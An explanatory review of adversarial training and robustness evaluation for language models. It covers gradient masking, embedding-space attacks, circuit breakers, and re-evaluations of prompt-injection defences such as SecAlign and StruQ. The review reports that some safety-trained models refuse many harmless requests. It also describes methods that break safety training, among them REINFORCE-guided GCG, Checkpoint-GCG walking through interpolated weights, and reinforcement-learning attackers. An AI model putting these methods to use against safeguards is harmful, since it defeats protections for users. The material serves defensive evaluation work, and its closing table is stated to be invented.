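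Xhonneux and colleagues then rewrote the harmful HarmBench requests politely and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Before training | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 0% | 10% | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 15% | – | – |
| Zephyr 7B | 52.5% | 0% | – | 12.5% |

Training reduced compliance with polite requests in every case except CAPO on Gemma, so the models had learned to refuse more than commands. But the R2D2 model, which had withstood GCG on every prompt, still complied with 12.5% of the polite requests, even though these involved no search. The CAT-trained Phi-3 also complied more often with polite requests (10%) than with GCG attacks (5%). The true rates may be higher, because Xhonneux and colleagues found several unsafe answers that their automatic classifier had marked as safe.

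The same dependence on phrasing makes models refuse harmless requests. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, while all the CAT and CAPO models except the CAT-trained Phi-3 answered at least 90%. Xhonneux and colleagues also asked the models 5,700 general-knowledge questions in chat format. The R2D2 model refused 308 and the CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217, whereas the original Zephyr refused none.

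A model whose refusals depend on a prompt's grammar can look robust if the test prompts have the same grammar as the training prompts. This is easy to miss when testing with GCG, because GCG leaves the original command in place.

Embedding training also protects against some attacks that rewrite the whole request. Fu and Wang tested DeepInception, which puts the request into a scenario people wrote in advance. CAT reduced its success rate from 58.5% to 0.2% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 39.8% to 5.8% on Vicuna 7B. The distribution gap therefore varies with the kind of rewriting, and success against one kind is weak evidence of success against another.

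### Mixing text attacks with embedding attacks

If coverage is the problem, an obvious remedy is to attack reworded prompts as well as the originals. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, did this by moving the centre of the embedding attack. CAT searches a small region around the original request, and their method, also called MixAT, searches the same-sized region around a rewording of it:

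$$T_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

By default, about half of the training batches use reworded requests and the rest use the originals. A language model rewords the requests using PAP, a collection of 40 persuasion strategies.

They compared this with training on the rewordings alone, and with DualAT, which alternates between rewordings and embedding attacks without combining them. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 40 HarmBench prompts. The last column also counts successes by four attacks not shown in the table.

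| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| CAT | 30% | 70% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewordings alone | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% |
| DualAT | 10% | 25% | 20% | 37.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15% |

As in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, each half of the training left a different weakness when used alone. CAT protected the model from GCG but not from PAIR, and training on rewordings did the reverse. MixAT did better than DualAT overall, which suggests that searching around the reworded prompts helps more than only including them.

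Percentages from a single run need caution. Dékány and colleagues ran the attacks on the same CAT-trained Zephyr three times, and PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of prompts. The share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeded ranged from 40% to 70%. The results for MixAT were more stable, at 12.5% to 17.5%.

They also trained a version of MixAT on attacks computed in advance against the original model, instead of attacks on the model as it changed. With this version, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of prompts for Llama 3 8B, up from 25% with standard MixAT, and on 25% for Zephyr, up from 12.5%. If training had badly masked the gradients, attacks on the current model should have become weak and taught it little. Those attacks were evidently still more useful for training than the precomputed ones, which is evidence against severe masking, though not against a milder form.

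Hu and colleagues tested the released MixAT model trained partly on GCG prompts. Inpainting broke it on 77% of tasks, and no other attack succeeded on more than 4%. They suggest that MixAT is vulnerable to inpainting because it trains on attacks tailored to one model, such as GCG. This can't be the whole explanation, since only about 10% of its training mix used GCG prompts and 45% used PAP rewordings, which are not tailored to any model. A simpler possibility is that PAP's 40 persuasion strategies cover only a small part of the ways to ask for something.

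### Coverage of replies

CAT and DAT measure the training loss on one fixed refusal and one fixed harmful reply per request, so a low loss does not guarantee that other harmful replies are unlikely. The split into search error and coverage error does not account for this problem. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) argues that covering more prompts cannot solve it.

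In 100,000 sampled replies to harmful requests, the DAT version of Llama 3 8B produced only 161 different replies, and one of them made up 99.7% of the total. The original model produced 67,289 different replies. When the DAT version of Qwen was given the first few words of a compliant answer to continue, its direct refusals disappeared within eight tokens. It usually produced unusable text instead of the harmful answer, so this is stronger evidence that the model learned something narrow than that it is dangerous.

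Their alternative trains the attacked model to imitate its own response to the unattacked request, at every point in the replies it actually produces. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 8% of tasks with this method, 47% with DAT and 96% with latent adversarial training. Most of DAT's failures came from PAIR, which succeeded on 38% of tasks in these tests but 8% in those of Hu and colleagues.

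The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replies, because the new method also trained on prompts from PAIR, GCG and the other attacks in the test. Better coverage of prompts could explain much of its advantage. On Qwen, the new method also complied with only 31.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 50.0% for DAT and 84.0% for the original model.

### Telling the causes apart

Gradient masking, an unfinished inner search and a distribution gap can all occur in the same model. Masking and an unfinished search are the hardest to tell apart, because a longer attack may find harmful embeddings in either case. In masking, training made the short attack less effective, whereas in an unfinished search the short attack was inadequate from the start.

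| Cause | What goes wrong | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | Training changes the model so that its gradients no longer lead to harmful inputs within the radius | The short attack nearly matches a thorough search of the same perturbation set early in training, then falls far behind while harmful inputs remain |
| Unfinished inner optimisation | The training attack has too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, to find the worst change | The short attack already falls well behind on the original model, the shortfall does not grow during training, and more or better-sized steps within the same radius remove it |
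| Distribution gap | The training prompts leave out whole ways of making a request | Thorough searches around the training prompts fail, but a new prompt succeeds with no change to its embeddings, and training on similar prompts for other tasks prevents it |

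## What happened when language-model defences met stronger attacks?

Several well-known language-model defences lost most or all of their measured robustness when researchers attacked them with better methods. Gradient masking explains little of this loss, because in most cases the original test was weak. Schwinn and colleagues had warned in 2023 that evaluators could easily overestimate defences without testing practices suited to language models, and had demonstrated the problem on a then-recent defence.

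### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defence that disrupts a model's hidden activations when it begins to produce harmful text. Training uses a set of harmful replies and a set of ordinary conversations, and compares the model with a frozen copy of the original:

$$L = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),\,h(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2$$

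Here h₀ and h are the hidden activations of the original and the trained model, x_s is a harmful text and x_r an ordinary one. The first term turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so this term has no further effect once the two directions are at right angles. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. The weight c_s falls by half during training, while c_r rises from zero until the two are equal.

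This training does not use an attack, so the model cannot learn to mask its gradients to defeat one, as it can in one-step adversarial training. A defence can still mask gradients in other ways.

Zou and colleagues tested the defence with many attacks, including an embedding attack with no limit on the size of the changes. The defence cut this attack's success rate from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral 7B and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. The figures for the original models were already a reason for doubt, because an attacker who can choose any vectors should succeed almost every time. On the original Llama 3, the embedding attack did worse than prefilling (84.9%), which involves no search.

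In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made three changes to the embedding attack. They replaced plain gradient steps, which had been very sensitive to the learning rate, with sign steps. They also started from a meaningful sentence instead of one repeated letter, because with the repeated letter the models would produce the harmful opening that the attack aimed for and then go on repeating the letter. Finally, they collected an output after every five steps and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 outputs for a request was harmful.

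| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Sign steps and a new start | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 outputs judged per request | 100% | 100% |

An automatic judge that checks 20 outputs also has 20 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless outputs, it would flag at least one in a set of 20 harmless outputs about 64% of the time. Such mistakes can be common. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 outputs that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them harmful. Schwinn and Geisler used a different judge and found one mistake when they checked 20 outputs by hand. Other outputs for the same request really were harmful, so judging errors probably don't explain their result.

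The same attack also succeeded on every request against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and a version of Mistral 7B, none of which had circuit breakers. We therefore can't tell from the 100% success rate whether circuit breakers make a model any safer, though it is evidence that the original test was too weak to support the claim of robustness to embedding attacks.

Most of this looks like weak evaluation rather than gradient masking, since the improved attack still followed the model's gradients. Gradients didn't cause some of the original failures, because the attack had reached its target opening. Masking remains a slight possibility because the improved attack switched to sign steps. If the defence had made the gradients smaller, plain gradient steps would have shrunk and weakened the attack, while sign steps would have kept their size. Schwinn and Geisler changed the steps and the start together,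 so their figures can't separate the two effects.

### Why unlimited embedding attacks stop being informative

The unlimited attack that Xhonneux and colleagues used as a check on CAT also broke every model. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, which trains a model to represent harmful instructions as if they were harmless, reports the same problem in its comparison of defences. This is unsurprising, because Gemma 2 9B represents each token with 3,584 numbers, so a 20-token request gives the attacker 71,680 to adjust. The attack only had to produce the first 16 tokens of a harmful reply.

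Limiting the size of the change, the usual remedy, did not look promising, because the changed vectors in successful attacks had almost the same length as the originals and a cosine similarity with them close to 1. This doesn't establish that harmful embeddings lie inside CAT's training radius, which was 5% on Mistral. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.99 means a distance of 14% of that length, while a cosine of 0.999 means 4.5%.

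In their paper, Easley and Farquhar chose two other restrictions. They limited how many coordinates of each vector the attacker could change, from 1 in 32 up to all of them. They also set every gradient entry below a small threshold to zero, which they found essential. With this threshold and all coordinates available, 500 steps of the attack broke the original Gemma 2 9B on 95.3% of requests, a version with circuit breakers on 93.7%, and a version trained with the adversarial form of their own method on 49.2%.

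The threshold makes these differences hard to interpret. It discards small gradients, so a defence that only shrank the gradients would score well. Since the attack almost always succeeded without the threshold, the discarded entries must have contained useful information. The 49.2% may therefore partly reflect smaller gradients rather than a lack of harmful embeddings. Limiting the number of coordinates the attacker may change avoids this problem because it doesn't interfere with the search.

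Text attacks on the same models give some independent support. A gradient attack that had to end on real tokens succeeded on 57.1% of requests against the original model, 22.2% with circuit breakers and 1.5% with the new method.

### When the attack aims at the wrong target

GCG and most similar attacks try to make a model begin its reply with a fixed opening that signals agreement. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can understate the risk. In one example, GCG raised the probability of the chosen opening on Gemma 1.1 7B to more than 60%, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly, so the search had optimised the wrong quantity. Targeting a fixed opening also leaves out every other way a model might give a harmful answer.

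If x′ is the altered prompt, the usual objective and their replacement are

$$\max_{x'}\;P(y_{\text{opening}}\mid x') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x')}\big[r(y)\big]$$

where r(y) is a score between 0 and 1 that a judge model gives for the harmfulness of a reply y. If the score equals the probability that the reply is harmful, the second expression is the probability that the model responds harmfully to x′. The attack can't differentiate through sampled text, so it uses REINFORCE, a standard estimator from reinforcement learning:

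$$\nabla \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r(y_i)-\bar r_{-i}\big)\,\nabla\log P(y_i\mid x')$$

Here r̄₋ᵢ is the average score of the other sampled replies. The attack makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. Each step uses up to four replies, including the usual opening, the model's current default reply and the most likely harmful reply found so far.

Geisler and colleagues left GCG's other settings alone, with 500 steps and a 20-token suffix, and ran both versions on 200 HarmBench requests.

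| Model | Fixed opening | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

Circuit breakers still reduced the better attack's success rate from 73% to 23%. The rate rose to 50% when the attack started with harmful replies that earlier attacks had obtained from the unprotected Llama 3, but that figure covers only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the unprotected model.

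In another experiment on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random token changes and used the new objective only to choose among them. This beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Gradients did help when the selection rule stayed the same, so they contained useful information, but GCG was limited more by its objective than by its gradients.

These figures call for some caution because the same judge guided the attack's search for harmful outputs and then counted its successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* singles out this attack as one that might learn to exploit its judge's errors. However, Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic errors in a random sample of outputs. They also added the new objective to a version of PGD that used a different judge during the search, and that attack's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 57% to 69%.

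The problem may be worse for models trained with CAT, which learn to make one fixed harmful reply to each request unlikely. GCG with a fixed opening tests something close to that objective, so its low success rates against these models could overstate their robustness even if their gradients are accurate.

### When the search starts in the wrong place

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. The defences StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune models to ignore such instructions. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found that the GCG attack failed against SecAlign largely because of the attack's starting point.

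GCG normally starts from a suffix of 20 identical punctuation marks and attacks the finished model. Checkpoint-GCG also uses copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. It first attacks an early copy, which is still easy to break. It then uses the suffix that works there as the starting point for attacking the next copy, and so on until it reaches the finished model. Neighbouring copies have similar parameters, so a suffix that works on one is probably close to a suffix that works on the next.

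On 50 samples, ordinary GCG with 500 steps succeeded 6% of the time against Llama 3 8B with SecAlign. Giving ordinary GCG as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used in total helped only slightly. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded up to 96% of the time against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ across three models. On another 20 samples, each with a different injected instruction, it succeeded against the same Llama model 80% of the time, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG with the same number of steps.

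Outside attackers don't normally have the saved copies, but they can approximate them if the original and defended weights are both public:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{defended}}, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

Yang and colleagues attacked 51 such mixtures in order, using about 1,200 steps per sample, and succeeded on 90% of 20 samples. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 70% to 97%, but even its lower end is far above the result for ordinary GCG.

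The suffixes also worked on new prompts. One suffix that Checkpoint-GCG optimised on ten prompts broke the SecAlign model on 75.3% of 198 others. It succeeded 63.9% of the time against a separate model that Meta released with a newer version of the defence. Suffixes from ordinary GCG never worked in either test. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models also failed to transfer to Meta's model.

Of these re-evaluations, this one found the closest thing to gradient masking. From the usual starting point, GCG could not use the finished model's gradients to find suffixes that existed, even with a larger budget. BEAST, which uses no gradients, had the same problem, and its success rate rose from 0% to 80% when it too went through the saved copies. Misleading gradients alone would not have stopped BEAST, so the defence seems to have made the loss hard for any local method to search from a distance,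 much as clean logit pairing and logit squeezing did in image classifiers.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest re-evaluation and covers 12 defences. Three add text to the prompt, three train the model, four use a separate filter, and two rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

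They used two main automated attacks and chose one to suit each defence. The first uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. For each sample, the model gets 32 sessions of five tries. It receives the target's response and a score after each try, and training updates its weights to favour what worked. It also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The second attack is a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target. Neither attack uses the target's gradients.

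All three defences that train the model failed. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers. In the original tests on Llama 3, GCG had succeeded on 2.5% and PAIR on 7.5%. The same attack also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, whose designers had reported low success rates. For MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% under a fixed set of attack prompts to 96% under the search attack. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, because the reinforcement-learning attack sometimes raised its score without achieving its aim.

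The next table compares models on 80 prompt-injection tasks, with no added filter or prompt defence. MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the first two rows show what the fine-tuning changed. The last column leaves out tasks on which the search never succeeded.

| Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
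| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Training more than doubled the number of queries the search needed, but it prevented very few attacks from eventually succeeding. The GPT-5 Mini row shows that a model can get a perfect score on a fixed set of prompts and still fail on three-quarters of the tasks.

Gradient masking can't explain MetaSecAlign's low original attack success rate, because the original test used fixed prompts, which don't rely on gradients. It probably doesn't explain the original circuit breakers results either, because attacks that don't use gradients also rarely succeeded in those tests. The earlier attacks on both defences had not searched widely enough or in the right places.

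Knowing about the defence also helped the attacker. MELON detects prompt injections by running the model a second time with a different request and comparing its actions in the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know it was in use, and 95% when the attacker had full details.

### The comparison with vision models

Nasr and colleagues compare the three trained defences with adversarial training on images, where training on fixed or weak perturbations also failed against adaptive attacks. They add that only methods that optimise the perturbations during training have produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

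The comparison suits defences trained on fixed examples of injected instructions. It suits circuit breakers less well, because their training set consists of harmful replies and their designers presented the method as an alternative to training on attacks. CAT optimises its perturbations during training, and none of the 12 defences used embedding attacks in this way, so the study is not direct evidence against CAT. But computing attacks during training isn't enough by itself, since FGSM training recomputes its attack for every batch and image classifiers trained that way still failed against stronger attacks.

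### Gradient attacks and people

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable, partly because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the model. They recommend methods that work directly with text. This is more an expert judgement than a measured result, since they ran a gradient attack, GCG, on only one of the 12 defences. It succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as the reinforcement-learning attack (98%). Attack methods are also still improving, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research has discovered new state-of-the-art algorithms.

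If gradient attacks on text often fail against ordinary models, their failure against an adversarially trained model is weak evidence of either robustness or masking. PGD is reliable enough on images that an unexpected failure is a reason to suspect masking, but GCG is not reliable enough on text to support the same inference.

People were the most successful attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with those of the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search attack succeeded on 20 (69%).

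The comparison favours the people, because it counts a task as a success if any one of them succeeded. Up to several hundred people tried each task, while the search was run once. Only three participants attempted all 29 tasks. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The 100% figure is good evidence that the search missed attacks that would have worked, but weaker evidence that a typical expert would beat it.

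### Failed searches

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran automated attack campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. They would have appeared secure in a test that stopped at 200 rounds. Filtering the model's output, by contrast, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

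Even a long search is a weak test of a defence if it never receives useful feedback. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence against prompt injection, ran an adaptive attack that learns from the target's responses. The attack received no signal to distinguish better attempts from worse ones, so the paper did not count its failure as evidence of robustness and limited its claims to attacks that don't adapt to the model.

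## How should a model be tested so that masking would show?

A test for masking has to compare attacks that follow the same rules, because otherwise a better result for one attack doesn't show that another missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues listed five results of such comparisons that should make an evaluator suspicious.

### Five warning signs

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack. Extra steps can only add options, so a multi-step attack that does worse has probably got stuck on a low peak in the loss.
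- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker can see everything the black-box attacker sees, and the gradients too. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this input by input, because an average can hide the inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some inputs. This attacker could replace the whole input, so the fault must lie with the attack. For images, changing every pixel value by half its range is already enough to turn any picture solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing at that radius.
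- Random sampling finds harmful inputs that the gradient attack missed. Guessing is a very poor way to search. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tries have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Harmful inputs that turn up by chance must be common, and a working gradient attack should have found them.
- A larger radius does not raise the success rate. Every change that the smaller radius allows is also allowed at the larger one.

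All five signs show that an attack is failing, but not why. A programming error can produce the same results as masking.

The first sign is also of little use for models trained against one-step attacks. The one-step attack usually fails on these models, so the multi-step attack does better, as it would on a model without masking. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, therefore added the opposite sign, a large gap between a one-step attack and stronger ones. This sign needs a comparison too, because undefended models also show a large gap.

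### Masked models that pass

Gomes ran several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8. The table gives accuracy under each attack, including SPSA, which is gradient-free. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the perturbations made by FGSM and ten-step PGD.

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
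| Trained with PGD | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Trained with FGSM, after collapse | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |

Feature Scatter, a published defence, shows almost none of the five signs. PGD was stronger than FGSM, the gradient-free attack only matched PGD, and PGD with no size limit reduced accuracy to zero. Doubling the radius lowered accuracy under PGD only from 67.5% to 61.5%, compared with a fall from 29.5% to 8.0% for the PGD-trained network. The small size of the drop was a hint of masking that an evaluator would have missed by checking only whether accuracy fell. AutoAttack then reduced the apparent robustness by more than 28 points.

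The cosine takes little compute and distinguishes Feature Scatter from the PGD-trained network. But it is just as low for the undefended network as for the collapsed one, so we can't identify masking from a low value without a robust network of the same design for comparison. Gomes acknowledges that this comparison is necessary. For language models, it would make more sense to track the value during training and investigate any drop.

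*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to the whole checklist: parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its designers had found none of the checklist's five signs, and Popovic and colleagues relied on that result instead of repeating the checks. They adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes at a radius of 4, with and without the noise. Under ten-step PGD, one version of the noise raised accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

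Their figures show that the first sign was absent because the noise made every gradient less reliable, which weakened both FGSM and PGD but left PGD the stronger attack. The network was still fairly robust because of its adversarial training, but the noise had not made it more so. Popovic and colleagues recommend averaging gradients as an extra check on randomised defences, and warn that even this may not reveal every case of masking.

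Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their own, longer checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". The signs are good reason to distrust a result, but not finding them is only weak evidence that the result is correct.

### Checking without gradients

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a gradient from outputs alone. The attacker draws random directions vᵢ whose entries are all +1 or −1, takes a small step of size c forwards and backwards along each, and averages the differences in the loss:

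$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+c\,v_i)-L(x-c\,v_i)}{2c}\,v_i$$

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack PixelDefend, a defence that redraws an image before classifying it. Their version of the defence had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack from the original tests, which used FGSM examples transferred from the undefended network. SPSA reduced that accuracy to about 10%. It also reduced accuracy from 15% to zero for an ImageNet classifier that compresses images before labelling them.

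They also tried SPSA on a network trained with PGD, where they did not expect masking. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. The 0.2% is the most informative figure, because two attacks can give similar accuracy while fooling the network on different images. Here, PGD succeeded on nearly every image where SPSA did.

The method becomes much weaker as the number of coordinates grows. With n random directions and d coordinates, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

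$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, a gradient estimated from 256 random directions has a cosine of about 0.28 with the true gradient. A 20-token prompt to a model with 4,096 numbers per token has 81,920 coordinates, and the same number of directions gives a cosine of about 0.06. A gradient-free attack on embeddings can therefore reveal masking if it succeeds, but its failure is only weak evidence that masking is absent.

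Carlini and colleagues note that randomised models are also hard for gradient-free attacks. Other models round their scores so coarsely that small changes to the input have no visible effect. Attacks that need only the final label still work on these models, but take many more queries.

### AutoAttack

Many weak evaluations fail because someone chose a poor step size or loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that nobody has to choose. It combines four attacks on image classifiers:

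- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also aimed at nine labels.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD sets its own step size. It starts with steps twice the radius of the perturbation set, which let it explore the whole set. At preset iterations, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each cut, it restarts from the best point so far. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size levels off after a few steps, often at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reaches. A flat loss curve therefore shows only that more steps of the same size won't help, which was also the problem in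 the sine example.

The new loss for the second attack deals with oversized logits, which had protected defensive distillation. Its basic form is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{w-s}{t_1-t_3}$$

where s is the logit of the correct label, w is the largest logit of any wrong label, and t₁ and t₃ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, the numerator and denominator both grow by 100 and the loss stays the same.

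Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Later results support treating it as only a minimum, since it missed most of the weakness that Zhang and colleagues exposed in the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence by adapting an attack to it.

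They also repeat a lesson from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which Tramèr and colleagues published in 2020. Known techniques are now usually enough to break a new defence, but testers must patiently keep trying them until one works or all have failed. Carlini and colleagues similarly describe adaptation as asking why existing attacks might fail on a particular defence and changing the attack accordingly.

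CAT's training attack starts from the unchanged prompt, uses sign steps and aims at one fixed harmful reply. An adaptive attack to test for masking would start from random points, try plain gradient steps as well as sign steps, and aim at several differently worded replies.

### Planting an example that the attack must find

When an attack fails, the evaluator normally can't tell whether a harmful input existed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) removes this uncertainty by modifying the model so that a harmful input is certain to exist.

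For each test image, the evaluator draws random points well inside the perturbation set and a few more on its edge, passes them all through the network, and records the output of the second-to-last layer. The evaluator then replaces the last layer with a new one, trained to give the inner points and the original image one label and the edge points another. If the new layer separates the points perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example within the perturbation set. The rest of the network is unchanged, so any masking it causes should remain. Finally, the evaluator runs the original attack on the modified network.

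The test needs tuning, because many planted points make it too easy, while even a good attack could miss a very small harmful region. Zimmermann and colleagues start with the hardest version and make it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. Then they give random guessing about the same number of tries. If guessing succeeds nearly as often, passing the test doesn't show that the attack is strong.

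They applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations they knew or later showed to be flawed, and it flagged 11. For one defence, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so its behaviour changed during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack always passed the test, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

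The test missed two cases. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had run it with the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this error because the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other case, Feature Scatter, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be useful. A defence can evidently pass both the check for the five signs and the planted-example test.

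### Testing a model trained with K embedding steps

No established procedure exists for language models trained with embedding attacks, but these checks can be adapted to them. Suppose that each training attack took K steps within a radius ε. A reasonable order is:

1. Fix the rules. Use the radius, the measure of size and the token positions from training, and choose prompts that the model did not train on. Calculate whether K steps could reach the edge of the perturbation set at all. Store the changes as 32-bit numbers, because small steps can vanish in shorter formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.0001 to 0.05 leaves the number unchanged.

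2. Run the training attack on the trained model, the original model and several checkpoints from training. Record the loss as well as the success rate, since the loss needs no judge and can show a change before any reply becomes harmful.

3. Search the same set thoroughly. Vary the step size between about ε/2 and ε/40 and use enough steps to cross the set several times. Start from at least ten random points, the number Carlini and colleagues suggest. Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step size needs only a loss and a projection, so it should work on embeddings too. Count a prompt as broken if any run breaks it. Stop when doubling the steps, doubling the starts and changing the step size each add almost nothing.

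4. Check that the search can detect masking. One control is a model that someone has deliberately trained with large single steps until it masks its gradients. Another is the planted example, using the model's last hidden layer at the end of the prompt as the input to the new layer. This would test whether gradients pass usefully through the network, though not whether the attack can control a long reply.

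5. Attack the same set in other ways. Besides SPSA, compute the changes on the original model and apply them to the trained one. The two models usually share the same token vectors, so a change that was within the radius stays within it.

6. Vary the radius, from zero through fractions of ε to many times ε. Success should never fall as the radius grows, and should eventually reach 100%. The smaller radii matter because collapsed image networks were sometimes most vulnerable to short steps. If success jumps just above ε, the model has learned to resist only changes of the size used in training. This is a limitation, but does not refute its robustness within ε.

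7. Attack with text. This follows different rules, so a success here can't show masking within the radius. GCG can still provide a separate check on gradients if the evaluator runs it three times with the same budget, shortlisting tokens with the trained model's gradients, with the original model's gradients and at random. All three versions search the same suffixes and measure the loss on the trained model. If the trained model's own gradients give the worst result, they are misleading the search.

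Errors in attack code can make a model look too weak as well as too strong, as happened in the first re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial examples and check them with a separate program. For embeddings, that program should measure the size of each change and rerun the model on the saved vectors.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the percentage of 100 test prompts that each attack breaks on a model trained with one full-radius step (K = 1). All attacks except those in the last two rows use the training radius ε.

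| Attack | Original model | After 60 updates | After 360 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack, one step of ε | 45 | 20 | 2 |
| Random half step, then half a gradient step | 43 | 21 | 18 |
| 10 steps of ε/4 | 78 | 32 | 25 |
| 200 steps of ε/10, 10 starts | 92 | 38 | 63 |
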